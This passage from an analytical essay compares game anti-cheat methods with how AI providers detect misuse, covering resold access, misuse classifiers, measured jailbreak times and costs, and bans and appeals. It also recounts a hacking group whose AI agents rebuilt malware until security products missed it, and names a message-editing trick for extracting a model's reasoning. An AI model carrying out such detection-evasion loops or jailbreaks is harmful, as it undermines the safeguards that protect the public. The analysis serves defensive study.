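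Most buyers of resold AI access probably use it for harmless work such as writing software. Every cheat sold can spoil matches for other players, whereas a programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a transfer station mainly breaks Anthropic's rules. If the station uses a stolen key, the key's owner is also a victim. But the same service can hide people with worse intentions. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. An investigator who sees only the account can't easily tell whether a series of requests came from one customer.

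On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September by people who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers who buy resold access may still need a jailbreak for some requests, but they don't have to open an account in their own name.

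Collins and colleagues' main result suggests that resale prices could be used to measure how well providers control access. If Anthropic made fraudulent accounts harder to open and cancelled stolen keys faster, resellers' costs should rise, and so should their prices. A resale price of 10 per cent of the official price would then be a sign that access is still easy to get. Price is a less reliable measure for AI access than for cheats, because a low price may also mean that the customer is getting a weaker model or a padded bill, or that the seller profits from the conversations. Anyone tracking these prices would also need to test what each reseller delivers.

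Providers could also reduce demand by selling to some of the people who now use resellers. Zhang and colleagues recommend academic discounts and sponsored access for researchers, which might win over a student who can't afford the official price. Neither measure would help customers in China as long as Anthropic refuses to sell there on national security grounds, and neither would attract criminals who want accounts in someone else's name.

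## Detection and evasion

On PCs, anti-cheat programs have gained deeper and deeper access to the player's machine, and cheat makers have kept finding places the programs couldn't inspect. Game companies now also search their own gameplay records, which is closer to how AI providers look for misuse.

### From known cheats to separate hardware

The oldest kind of anti-cheat works like antivirus software, comparing the files and running programs on the player's machine with fingerprints of known cheats. This reliably finds copies of a public cheat, but only after the company has obtained one, and the cheat's maker can alter the code until the fingerprint no longer matches. Honest players lose some privacy, because the scan may extend to programs and records unrelated to the game. Alangari and Alharbi cite a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that EU rules generally require informed consent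 for looking beyond the game, for instance by taking screenshots. Greidanus also found that most game companies' policies mention anti-cheat only vaguely.

Cheat makers then moved their code into the Windows kernel, where it could hide from anti-cheats that ran as ordinary programs. Game companies responded with anti-cheat drivers that also run in the kernel. Windows normally admits only kernel code with an approved digital signature, so cheat makers began exploiting flaws in drivers that legitimate hardware companies had signed. Ransomware gangs use the same technique. According to Collins and colleagues, several anti-cheats block these flawed drivers, including four that criminals had used in malware campaigns. This protects players, but a kernel anti-cheat also gives a game company access to everything on their machine, and a bug in its driver can crash the computer or open it to attackers.

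A driver that starts with the game may start too late, because a cheat that is already running can hide from it. Vanguard, the anti-cheat that Riot Games built for Valorant, therefore starts with Windows, so a program with full access to the machine is running before the owner opens a game. Some anti-cheats also require Secure Boot, a setting that lets the computer load only approved software as it starts. Alangari and Alharbi cite a study by Dorner and Klausner that found "rootkit-like properties" in Vanguard and in FACEIT AC, another anti-cheat that loads at start-up. A rootkit is malware that hides deep in the operating system. The two anti-cheats resemble rootkits in their methods, such as protecting themselves aggressively and continuously logging hardware identifiers, but not in their purpose.

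Windows' Kernel Patch Protection crashes the machine if it detects that the kernel has been altered. Collins and colleagues found that Vanguard alters the kernel to catch code running where cheats tend to hide, and suppresses the Windows check so that the machine keeps working. They still conclude that a computer is never as safe as when its user is playing Fortnite or Valorant. That may well be true of the attacks they studied, but relying on Vanguard means trusting Riot with a job that Microsoft used to do.

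These defences led some cheat makers to move their software off the gaming PC. One kind of cheat uses a card in the PC that reads the game's memory directly and sends the data to a second machine, so no cheat software runs where the anti-cheat can find it. Anti-cheat developers responded by having their software inspect every connected device, on honest players' machines too, and disable the cards it recognised. Cheat makers now disguise the cards as ordinary hardware, such as network adapters.

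Cheats based on computer vision use a separate device to analyse the picture on the screen, work out where to aim and send the movement back as if it came from a mouse. They don't read the game's memory. SecureWorld's *AI Is Cheating at Video Games* (2026) reports that companies now sell such devices to ordinary consumers, and that some gaming monitors can highlight enemies by themselves. The article overstates the case when it calls the method undetectable, because it also describes how servers can detect inhuman aiming. Cheats that use only the picture also can't reveal enemies hidden behind walls.

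A comparison by Lehtonen, which Alangari and Alharbi reproduce, scores each defence from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Defence | Resistance to tampering | Non-invasiveness | Ease of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for known cheats | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kernel driver | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Statistics on the server | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Letting the server decide results | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are one author's judgements, and some look odd. A kernel driver gets a better score for non-invasiveness than a scan for known cheats, although many kernel drivers run the same scans with more access. The high scores for server statistics are easier to defend, because players install nothing, which also leaves cheat makers no program to reverse-engineer.

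### Detection from records of play

Valve built one of the first large systems of this kind, VACnet, for Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reports how the Valve programmer John McDonald described it in 2018. For every shot, VACnet receives the movement of the player's aim from half a second before to a quarter of a second after, along with the weapon, the distance and the result. One shot isn't enough to convict anyone, so the model analyzes 140 shots together and estimates how likely a jury of human players would be to convict the shooter after watching a recording.

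The jury convicted in 15 to 30 per cent of cases reported by ordinary players and 80 to 95 per cent of those reported by VACnet. Valve ran about 600,000 matches a day, and each took four minutes to analyse, so the system needed 2.4 million minutes of processing a day, or about 1,700 processors running non-stop.

The conviction rate measures how often the jury agreed with VACnet, not how many cheaters VACnet missed. VACnet's judgments were also not independent of the jury's, because it learned from the jury's earlier verdicts. If jurors regularly mistook brilliant players for cheaters, or overlooked subtle cheating, the model would tend to make the same mistakes. McDonald acknowledged that subtle cheating remained hard to detect.

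The rate also changed as cheaters adapted. It could approach 100 per cent just after Valve retrained the model on a new cheat, and it stood at 99 per cent for a while when Valve quietly extended VACnet to two-against-two matches. The abstract of the talk, McDonald (2018), says that regular retraining lets the model detect new cheats within hours, and that certain types of cheat had become a hundred times rarer. The hundredfold figure is Valve's own, and the abstract doesn't name the types.

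A more recent detection system comes with public data, so outsiders can check it. *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) analysed recordings of 2,903 Counter-Strike 2 matches from 5EPlay, a Chinese gaming platform. The system needs only the vertical and horizontal angles of a player's view, which every shooter game records. For each kill, it calculates the speed, acceleration and changes of direction of the player's aim over about one and a half seconds. One model scores each kill, and another combines a player's kills in a match into a verdict on whether the player cheated. The analysis takes less than ten seconds a match on ordinary processors.

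The paper reports a recall of up to 90.7 per cent with a false positive rate of 4.1 per cent, but neither figure has its usual meaning. Recall is usually the share of cheaters that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of honest players it flags. Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the results for cheaters and honest players, weighted by the size of each group, so their "recall" is the share of all players whom XGuardian classified correctly. On the paper's default test, that share was 88.9 per cent, lower than the 93.2 per cent that a program would score by clearing everybody.

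Readers can calculate the usual rates from the group sizes and published scores, which together determine the counts to within a player or two.

| Default test | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 127 cheaters | About 96 | About 31 |
| 1,754 honest players | About 178 | About 1,576 |

XGuardian therefore caught about 76 per cent of the cheaters and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the honest players. Roughly two in three of the players it flagged were innocent. These figures also cast doubt on the claim that it produces 1.71 times fewer false positives than the platform's existing anti-cheat, which had a recall of 47.5 per cent and a false positive rate of 10.1 per cent. If those two rates were calculated in the usual way, XGuardian catches many more cheaters but wrongly flags about the same share of honest players.

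XGuardian is still useful if people make the final decision, as Zhang and colleagues insist they must. It marks the moments that look suspicious, so a reviewer doesn't have to watch a whole match. In a small trial, four experienced reviewers all cleared an honest player whom XGuardian had wrongly flagged, although two were less confident than when they had judged a similar player without its help. The system also caught 18 of 22 cheaters whose aiming most resembled that of honest players. It can't judge someone who makes no kills, or detect a cheat that doesn't affect how a player aims. The labels could be wrong, because a cheater whom neither the platform nor its reviewers noticed would be labelled honest.

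### Delayed bans and traps

An operator who can detect a cheat doesn't always ban its users straight away, because an immediate ban helps the cheat maker work out what gave the cheat away. If accounts running Tuesday's version disappear on Tuesday evening and those on Monday's version survive, the maker knows which change to undo. The cause is much harder to find if all the bans arrive together a month later, after a dozen updates.

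Delaying a ban catches more users but allows more cheating in the meantime. Suppose a cheat program has 1,000 users and gains 100 more every day. An immediate ban catches 1,000 people and prompts the seller to start on a fix, while a ban after 30 days catches 4,000. During the delay, the original users each cheat for 30 days and the newcomers for an average of 15, which makes 75,000 days of cheating. An immediate ban would not have prevented all of it, because the seller might have repaired the program within days and many of the same people would have used the new version.

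A trap can make a delayed ban more certain as well as larger. In February 2023, Valve banned more than 40,000 players of the strategy game Dota 2 whose cheats read hidden information from the game's client. *Valve uses "honeypot" to catch and permanently ban 40,000 cheaters in Dota* (Kerr, 2023) quotes the company's account of how it caught them. Once Valve understood the cheats, it released an update that added a section of data the game never reads in normal play, so only software searching through the client would read it. Valve recorded which accounts did so and banned them over several weeks. It also fixed the flaw that had made the cheats possible.

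The trap worked so well because honest players had no reason to touch the data, so Valve didn't need to decide whether someone's play was suspiciously good. Valve could use the trap only once on this scale because it then announced how the trap had worked, saying it wanted to make an example of the case. Killian (2023), in *How Valve Set A Trap*, gives a more mundane reason for banning in waves, which is that waves are easier to manage.

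### When most of the people flagged are innocent

Most detectors are more likely than Valve's trap to flag innocent users, and even a small error rate matters when nearly everybody is innocent. Suppose a detector on a service with 10 million users catches 90 per cent of offenders and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent users. The table shows how the results depend on the number of offenders.

| Offenders among 10 million users | Offenders flagged | Innocent users flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
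|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | 90,000 | 9,900 | About 10% |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 9,000 | 9,990 | About 53% |
| 100 (0.001%) | 90 | About 10,000 | About 99% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The number of innocent users it flags hardly changes, because close to 10 million users are innocent in every row, while the number of offenders falls a thousandfold. If an operator banned everyone flagged, nine in ten bans would be correct when 1 per cent of users cheated, but only one in 100 would be correct when 100 users did.

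Nearly 7 per cent of the players in XGuardian's default test were cheaters. If only 1 per cent were cheaters and XGuardian's error rates stayed the same, about 93 per cent of the players it flagged would be innocent.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the operator ran everyone flagged in the bottom row through another such detector with the same error rates, about 81 of the 90 offenders would remain flagged, but only about ten of the 10,000 innocent users. The innocent share would fall from 99 to 11 per cent. But if both detectors were trained on the same examples, they might flag the same innocent people, and the second check would help very little. Human reviewers are more likely to catch such errors, but somebody has to pay them to read about 10,000 cases to find 90 offenders.

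Cheating in a popular shooter may resemble the top row, while the most feared kinds of AI misuse, such as work on biological weapons, are probably much closer to the bottom row. The right response then depends on how much harm a mistake does. Wrongly refusing to answer one question is a nuisance, but a wrongful ban can take away years of a player's purchases or cut a business off from software it depends on.

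### How AI providers detect misuse

AI providers look for misuse in users' requests, the model's answers and account activity. An input classifier checks a request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. Checking both is useful because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful answer. None of this requires a program on the user's machine, but honest users still lose privacy because the provider's software examines their conversations.

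In early 2025 Anthropic published trials of its "Constitutional Classifiers", which are trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that worked for all ten. That version refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then tested an improved one on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by nearly 24 per cent. In a public challenge that lasted about a week, four participants got past all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak.

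In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer system, in which a check that uses little computing power screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more. The system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is a share of exchanges, not of people. If refusals fell at random, somebody who had 1,000 exchanges with the model would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one. But a biologist is much more likely than a novelist to trigger a biology classifier, so most users may never notice it while a few run into it every week. Some of the refusals are correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals is below 0.05 per cent.

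A developer can make any classifier look better by reporting only its false positives or only its false negatives. A model that refused every request, for example, would never help a criminal, but it would also fail every harmless request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, and also tests whether the refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. XGuardian's figures need the same precaution, since a program that cleared every player would never accuse an innocent one but would catch no cheaters.

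Accounts provide other clues, such as how someone pays, where requests come from and how many arrive at once. VACnet needed 140 shots to judge one player, and a single AI request is often as ambiguous as a single shot. One question about a software weakness proves little, but the same question about 50 unrelated companies is more suspicious. Links between accounts matter for the same reason. Alibaba's distillation campaign spread its traffic over thousands of accounts, so its full size was visible only when they were examined together. The resale of access makes such patterns harder to detect, because unrelated customers may share one account and a single customer may use many.

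### How long the safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. An expert defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

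The protection was also uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies put the time needed to break it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In the institute's data, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The amount of work the developer had put into the defences mattered most.

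Breaking cyber safeguards has since taken a similar amount of time. In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

AI companies still differ widely in how well their models resist jailbreaking. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, but that jailbreaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. That is not much more than a month's subscription to the most expensive game cheats.

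These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's trial, in which thousands of hours of attacks produced nothing, because an hour from one of the institute's specialists isn't equivalent to an hour from a volunteer, and the tests covered different systems and questions. "Held" in FAR.AI's test means only that the model withstood those attacks, and others might still break it. The times are most useful for comparing defences that the same team has attacked. They are a poor guide to how long novices would need, which the institute expects to be far longer unless an expert publishes the method.

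Blocking a request with a classifier, unlike delaying a ban, shows the attacker at once that the attempt failed, so they can try another wording. A provider could instead let suspicious requests through and watch, as Valve did with Dota 2, but waiting can do much more harm with AI misuse than with cheating in a game. A cheater who plays for another month spoils some matches. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Providers can sensibly refuse the dangerous request immediately and delay only the ban, which gives them time to find connected accounts, though even that is risky if the attacker can still use the account for other work.

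Traps for people who misuse AI are also harder to build. Valve could plant data that no honest player would read, but a researcher, a novelist or a worried parent might ask a model almost any question that a criminal might ask.

### Malware that AI agents rebuild

Evading detection used to take skilled people time. Hackers used a set of tools until security companies recognised it, and then had to build another. GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking espionage group that hijacked hotel Wi-Fi, automated this rebuilding.

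Anthropic uses the label GTG-20006 for a hacking group and says its findings are consistent with public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, which is linked to the Russian state. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies in the drone industry. The group used AI agents to test whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested the malware until it was no longer detected. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Some of the malware also stopped security updates on the victim's computer, so that the computer would not receive new fingerprints for detecting malware.

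Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". The claim is plausible for fingerprints. A security company has to find the malware, analyse it and distribute an update, and the attacker has the advantage if an agent can make that work worthless overnight. But Anthropic says only that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders develop them. It doesn't report how long the agents took to rebuild the malware, how many new versions they made or how often those versions went undetected on a victim's network.

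The game industry has faced a version of this problem for years. According to Zhang and colleagues, sellers of paid cheats often update them automatically to avoid detection, and commercial anti-cheats lag behind. Fingerprints became less useful in games well before AI agents arrived. Anti-cheat companies survived by adding other methods, most of which are relevant to GTG-20006 because the attacker can't easily test against them in private.

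The agents' loop depends on finding out quickly and reliably whether a security product detects a file. Anyone who can obtain the product can test this in a laboratory. They can't run the same test against a model on Valve's servers that evaluates 140 shots and gives no visible result for weeks, or against a bank's private record of how its staff normally use their computers. Against such defences, an agent can produce a thousand variants and still not know which one would escape detection. Automation probably does break the old cycle of detection and evasion where defenders rely on fingerprints, but much less where they keep detection results to themselves.

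Jailbreaking is easier to automate, because the attacker can see from a refusal that an attempt failed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a search probably needs many failed attempts, though, and the provider can see all of them. An account that sends hundreds of slightly different forbidden requests looks nothing like the account of a biologist who gets an occasional refusal. To use that evidence, the provider has to examine requests together, across linked accounts, instead of judging each one separately.

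Defenders can automate too, as Valve did when it retrained VACnet within hours. GTG-20006 ran part of its loop on Claude, so Anthropic could observe the rebuilding and close the accounts, an opportunity that earlier victims of Russian espionage lacked. The group could run the same loop on an open-weight model, and then only the people it attacked would have a chance to notice.

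## Bans, hidden penalties and return under a new name

Operators usually ban the account of an offender they catch, but that person may be back under another name the same evening. Whether bans deter anyone depends on how much an offender gains before each ban and how much a new account costs.

### When a ban deters

Suppose an operator has the same chance of banning an offender every day. At 10 per cent a day, an account lasts ten days on average, and at 20 per cent it lasts five. Offending therefore pays as long as:

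gain per day ÷ daily chance of a ban > cost of a new account

The table applies this to a player who cheats in a free game and to a reseller of access to an AI model. All the numbers are invented.

| Case (invented numbers) | Gain per day | Daily chance of a ban | Average gain per account | Cost of a new account | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheater | $0.50 | 10% | $5 | $2 | Yes |
| Cheater, faster detection | $0.50 | 30% | $1.67 | $2 | No |
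| Cheater, dearer accounts | $0.50 | 10% | $5 | $50 | No |
| Cheater, weakened cheat | $0.10 | 10% | $1 | $2 | No |
| Reseller | $20 | 20% | $100 | $5 | Yes |
| Reseller, faster detection | $20 | 80% | $25 | $5 | Yes |
| Reseller, dearer accounts | $20 | 20% | $100 | $150 | No |

Faster detection is enough to stop this cheater but not this reseller. To make the reseller lose money on $5 accounts, the provider would have to close them within six hours on average.

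The calculation leaves out whatever else the offender loses with the old account. A player who has spent $500 on costumes for a character would lose much more than $2, so the threat of a ban may work well. Resellers, and cheaters who play on bought accounts, have nothing in those accounts worth protecting.

Phillip Koskinas of Riot's anti-cheat team, writing as mirageofpenguins in Riot's developer blog, */dev*, put the price of a replacement League of Legends account at about $1.99 in 2024. Cheaters were then playing more than 45 games before a ban, so replacing the account cost them about 4 cents a game at most. Riot brought Vanguard to the game that year, and his follow-up in the same blog reports that the number of games before a ban fell below ten. If accounts still cost the same, that is at least 20 cents a game. The share of ranked games with a cheater fell below 1 per cent for the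 first time in nearly four years. An extra 16 cents or so a game can hardly explain that fall, and Koskinas credits much of the immediate drop to features that stop cheats from working at all.

A lapse in enforcement is better evidence that the chance of a ban matters. Riot releases no updates during its winter holiday, so cheat makers face no new detections. Koskinas reports in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that at the turn of 2025, cheaters briefly appeared in 10 per cent of ranked Valorant games in Brazil. After the holiday, the worldwide figure dropped back below 1 per cent. Some of the rise may have come from people who started cheating because it had become safer. But the share would have risen even without new cheaters, because those Riot would normally have removed kept playing.

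Quick bans have a side effect that Koskinas calls "ragehacking", in which players cheat as blatantly as they can while the account lasts. The median Valorant cheater in 2024 completed only six games before a ban, and many cheated this way. Riot responded by promising to restore the ranking points of players who had lost to a cheater.

### Cheap names and suspicion of newcomers

When players can freely take new names, honest newcomers suffer for what returning offenders do. Friedman and Resnick (2001) show why in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a model in which players are paired at random each round and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what has been done under a name, and after each round a fixed share of players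 leaves for good and is replaced by newcomers.

Honesty is easy to sustain when names are permanent. Players cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so the extra point from cheating isn't worth losing their cooperation in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can collect the 2 points and return as an apparently innocent newcomer. Cheating then stops being worthwhile only if newcomers are worse off than established players. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players often cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway.

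The dues must be just large enough to cancel the gain from one betrayal. If 10 per cent of players leave after each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58 per cent of their meetings. Over an average stay of ten rounds, a player then scores about 9.5 points instead of 10. The loss is small, but it falls on people when they join, and most of them have done nothing wrong.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than distrusting newcomers. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, which would deter cheating without singling out newcomers. But one vandal, or one person who pressed the wrong key, could then end cooperation for everyone.

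A League of Legends account can't enter ranked matches until it reaches level 30. Honest beginners have to play their way there, but a banned cheater can buy an account that a bot has already levelled. In mirageofpenguins's 2020 post in */dev*, Koskinas wrote that getting around bans was almost the only remaining reason to run such bots. The level requirement deters offenders only if they have to do the levelling themselves, so in 2024 Riot tried to cut off the supply of accounts. Its anti-cheat software, Vanguard, reduced the time that bots spent in the game from more than a million hours a day to under 5,000, and Riot removed 3.5 million bot accounts that sellers hadn't yet sold.

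Anthropic has at least one rule that applies only to newcomers. Since it released Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts have been unable to edit the messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation. Editing them is a common trick for getting the model to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic may trust older accounts more, or may not want to break software that existing customers use.

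### Phones, hardware and identity numbers

An operator can also charge an entry fee, in money or in something else that is hard to get twice. Friedman and Resnick point out that the same fee may keep out poorer honest people and still be too low to deter rich offenders.

Blizzard ran into the first of these problems in October 2022, when it required a phone number from everyone who wanted to play the shooter Overwatch 2. PC Gamer's *Overwatch 2 drops phone number requirement* explains that one aim was to make it harder for suspended players to return. After many complaints, Blizzard exempted most existing players but kept the rule for new accounts, according to its *Defense Matrix activated! Fortifying gameplay integrity and positivity in Overwatch 2*. Blizzard later reviewed which barriers were keeping people out and began accepting prepaid phones as well. This helped people without a phone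 contract, but it probably also made another number cheaper for a banned player to get.

A hardware ban blocks the computer along with the account. GamesRadar+ reported that League of Legends introduced such bans in May 2024. On Windows 11, Vanguard requires the computer to have a working TPM, a security chip whose identity is very hard to change, so a banned player may have to replace part of the machine. But Koskinas writes that no ban is truly permanent and that a determined cheater will eventually get back in. Some North American cheaters spend more than $1,000 on cheating equipment, so the price of new parts may not put them off.

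Hardware bans can also hit the wrong person, such as someone who buys a banned player's old computer. Riot exempted internet cafés, where many customers share each machine, but found that earlier customers or the owners had installed cheats on the PCs in many Turkish cafés. It then withdrew the exemption from cafés that kept offending.

Banned players find it hardest to return in South Korea, because they need a national identity number to play. Koskinas says bans tied to these numbers are remarkably effective, since cheaters have to buy a new identity to keep playing. China has identity requirements too, but many Chinese cheaters avoid them by connecting to servers in other Asian countries.

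### Penalties that leave the account open

If a penalty makes cheating less rewarding without closing the account, the cheater has less reason to buy a new one. Call of Duty's anti-cheat team uses such penalties on players it has verified as cheaters. "Damage Shield" weakens a cheater's shots so much that the target can fight back, and "Cloaking" makes honest players invisible to the cheater. Call of Duty (2022) describes Damage Shield as the fans' favourite, because the intended victim can see it working.

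Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) announces "Hallucinations", decoys that copy a real player's movements and that only cheaters can detect. While a cheater wastes time on the decoys, the developers collect data that helps them recognise other users of the same cheat. They can also place a hidden decoy near a suspect to see whether the suspect reacts. They withdrew another penalty, "Quicksand", which slowed or froze cheaters and sometimes scrambled their controls. It worked well in testing, but honest players found it distracting to come across an enemy moving very slowly.

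Valve's Trust Factor system for Counter-Strike instead estimates how likely each player is to cheat and matches the most likely cheaters with one another. WIN.gg's *Valve used Overwatch to train machines to combat CSGO cheating* reports that Valve ran the system for six months before telling players. Valve's John McDonald recalled that when someone complained on the company's forums during that time that the game was full of cheaters, Valve would look that person up and find a user tied to 50 accounts, 49 of them banned for cheating.

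Matching suspected cheaters with each other requires less proof than banning them, and a mistake does less damage but can be harder to correct. According to Steam Support, players can raise their Trust Factor only by continuing to play legitimately. A player with an undeserved low score has to do that while matched with cheaters, and has no verdict to appeal.

Riot tried a similar approach with bots in League of Legends. It restricted them to one game mode, where their poor results meant they were mostly matched with each other. When Riot closed that mode, the bots moved into others and players' reports of them doubled overnight. Riot then concentrated on banning the bots that players would see, until about 80 per cent of the levelling bots were playing in teams of five against the computer. The total number of bots had hardly changed, but reports fell sharply. That is a reasonable result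 for a game, where bots don't spoil matches for players who never meet them. Keeping abusers away from other users would do little for the victims of AI misuse, because most of them are outside the service.

### Who offends again

The most encouraging results come from Riot's work on abusive chat. Many suspended players didn't know what they had done wrong and behaved the same way when they returned, so Riot's researchers tried giving them more information and giving it sooner. The researchers counted players as reformed if they stayed out of further trouble. Scientific American gives the period as three months.

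| What the player received | Share who reformed |
|---|---|
| The type of offence only | 50% |
| The chat log and the reasons for the penalty | 65% or 70% |
| The same evidence within minutes, from an automated system | 92% |

MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015) gives the figure as 65 per cent, and Scientific American gives it as 70. Neither article reports that Riot assigned players to these treatments at random. The automated system may have caught more people who had a single outburst and were unlikely to repeat it anyway. Players who quit or switched accounts would also have counted as reformed. The increase from 50 to 92 per cent is still large enough that prompt explanations probably helped.

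Cheaters respond very differently. Riot once let banned cheaters return if they sent in a handwritten apology, and many hired somebody on the freelance site Fiverr to write it. Within six months, Riot had banned 91 per cent of the reinstated accounts for cheating again. These players had gone to some trouble to return, so the figure may not hold for all cheaters, but it strongly suggests that for most of them cheating was not a one-time lapse.

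Call of Duty had more mixed results in 2023, when it began detecting add-on devices that give players an unfair advantage and responding with warnings and penalties. Use of the devices fell by 59 per cent within two weeks, but 43 per cent of the users concerned used one again in that time.

Explaining a penalty works well for abusive chat because the evidence is the player's own words. Explaining a cheating ban in the same detail would help the cheat's maker fix whatever gave it away. A clear warning from an AI provider may be enough for a customer who didn't realise that a request broke the rules, but it is less likely to stop a reseller who already knows they are breaking them.

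Riot has not settled on one approach even for chat. *Punishment and Its Discontents*, a study of permanent bans in League of Legends, argues that the bans do less to discipline players than to create a stereotype of "the most toxic player". In May 2025 one of the game's lead designers described a move from harsh punishment towards reform, according to Twogpedia's *Riot Games Reveals Details of Punishment System* (2025). But in 2026 Riot Games' */dev* announced bans from play, not just chat, for hate speech and threats. Players had told the company that it felt wrong to see people who had "said awful things" go straight into another match, so Riot was partly responding to other players' sense of justice, which reoffending rates don't measure.

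### Wrongful bans and appeals

Wrongful bans often come in batches, because a faulty rule catches everyone who fits it. In July 2010 Valve's anti-cheat wrongly banned about 12,000 players of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. Valve's Steam software had been updating the game's files, and the anti-cheat flagged the resulting mismatch as tampering. Valve lifted the bans and gave the players a free game. When Riot finds that a Vanguard rule was wrong, it likewise reverses every ban that came from it. A batch is fairly easy to correct, since one successful complaint can clear thousands of people, but a player whom a detector misjudged individually has to win an appeal alone.

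Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The overturned bans equal about 11 per cent of the appeals and 0.4 per cent of all bans, but neither percentage is an error rate.

The 11 per cent covers only people who appealed, and roughly 96 per cent of banned accounts had no appeal. An innocent customer has more reason to contest a ban than a reseller with thousands of fake accounts, so wrongful bans are probably more common among the appeals than among bans in general.

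The 0.4 per cent figure would be accurate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and Anthropic had decided every case correctly. Some innocent users surely gave up or went to a competitor. If, for illustration, only one in five of them appealed and the reviewers made no mistakes, there would have been 210,000 wrongful bans, or 1.8 per cent of the total. Reviewers may also have given second chances to people who had broken the rules, which would lower the estimate.

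The total of 11.4 million isn't a count of dangerous people either, because one person can hold thousands of accounts and the total includes users whose only offence was connecting from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. Like CCP's ban counts, it also depends on the effort put into enforcement. Riot Games' */dev* (2025) reports that better detection let the company ban ten times as many players a day for deliberately ruining games, though the number of players doing so had presumably not risen tenfold.

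Game companies publish much lower figures for mistakes, but they measure different things.

| Source of the bans | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 0.4% of bans | Bans overturned on appeal for any reason |
| Vanguard in League of Legends, first three months (2024) | Under 0.01% of bans | Bans reversed because the software or behaviour was not a League of Legends cheat |
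| Riot's system for abusive chat (2015) | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) | "False positives", not further defined |

Vanguard had led to more than 175,000 bans by then, so Riot was admitting to fewer than 18 mistakes. That count left out people whose accounts a cheater had stolen, by far the most common reason for a reversal, and people who had bought or borrowed banned hardware. Riot may have correctly detected cheating in those cases, but the person who lost the account was innocent. An AI provider faces the same problem when it cancels a key that a hacker has stolen from a legitimate customer.

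The length of a mistaken ban also matters. Riot says players it counted as false positives got their accounts back in under 72 hours on average, but even that could be too slow for a business that depends on an AI model. The law firm Fenwick notes that secrecy about detection makes users more likely to see bans as arbitrary. Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems* (2026) advises game studios to consider how they document appeals and whether people meaningfully review automated decisions, which is sensible advice for AI providers too.

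### How resellers survive bans

The resellers that supply Chinese AI developers run their networks expecting to lose accounts. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that these networks have no single point of failure and that a new account replaces each banned one. For example, after Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool, Alibaba quickly switched to a second. The banned accounts had used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

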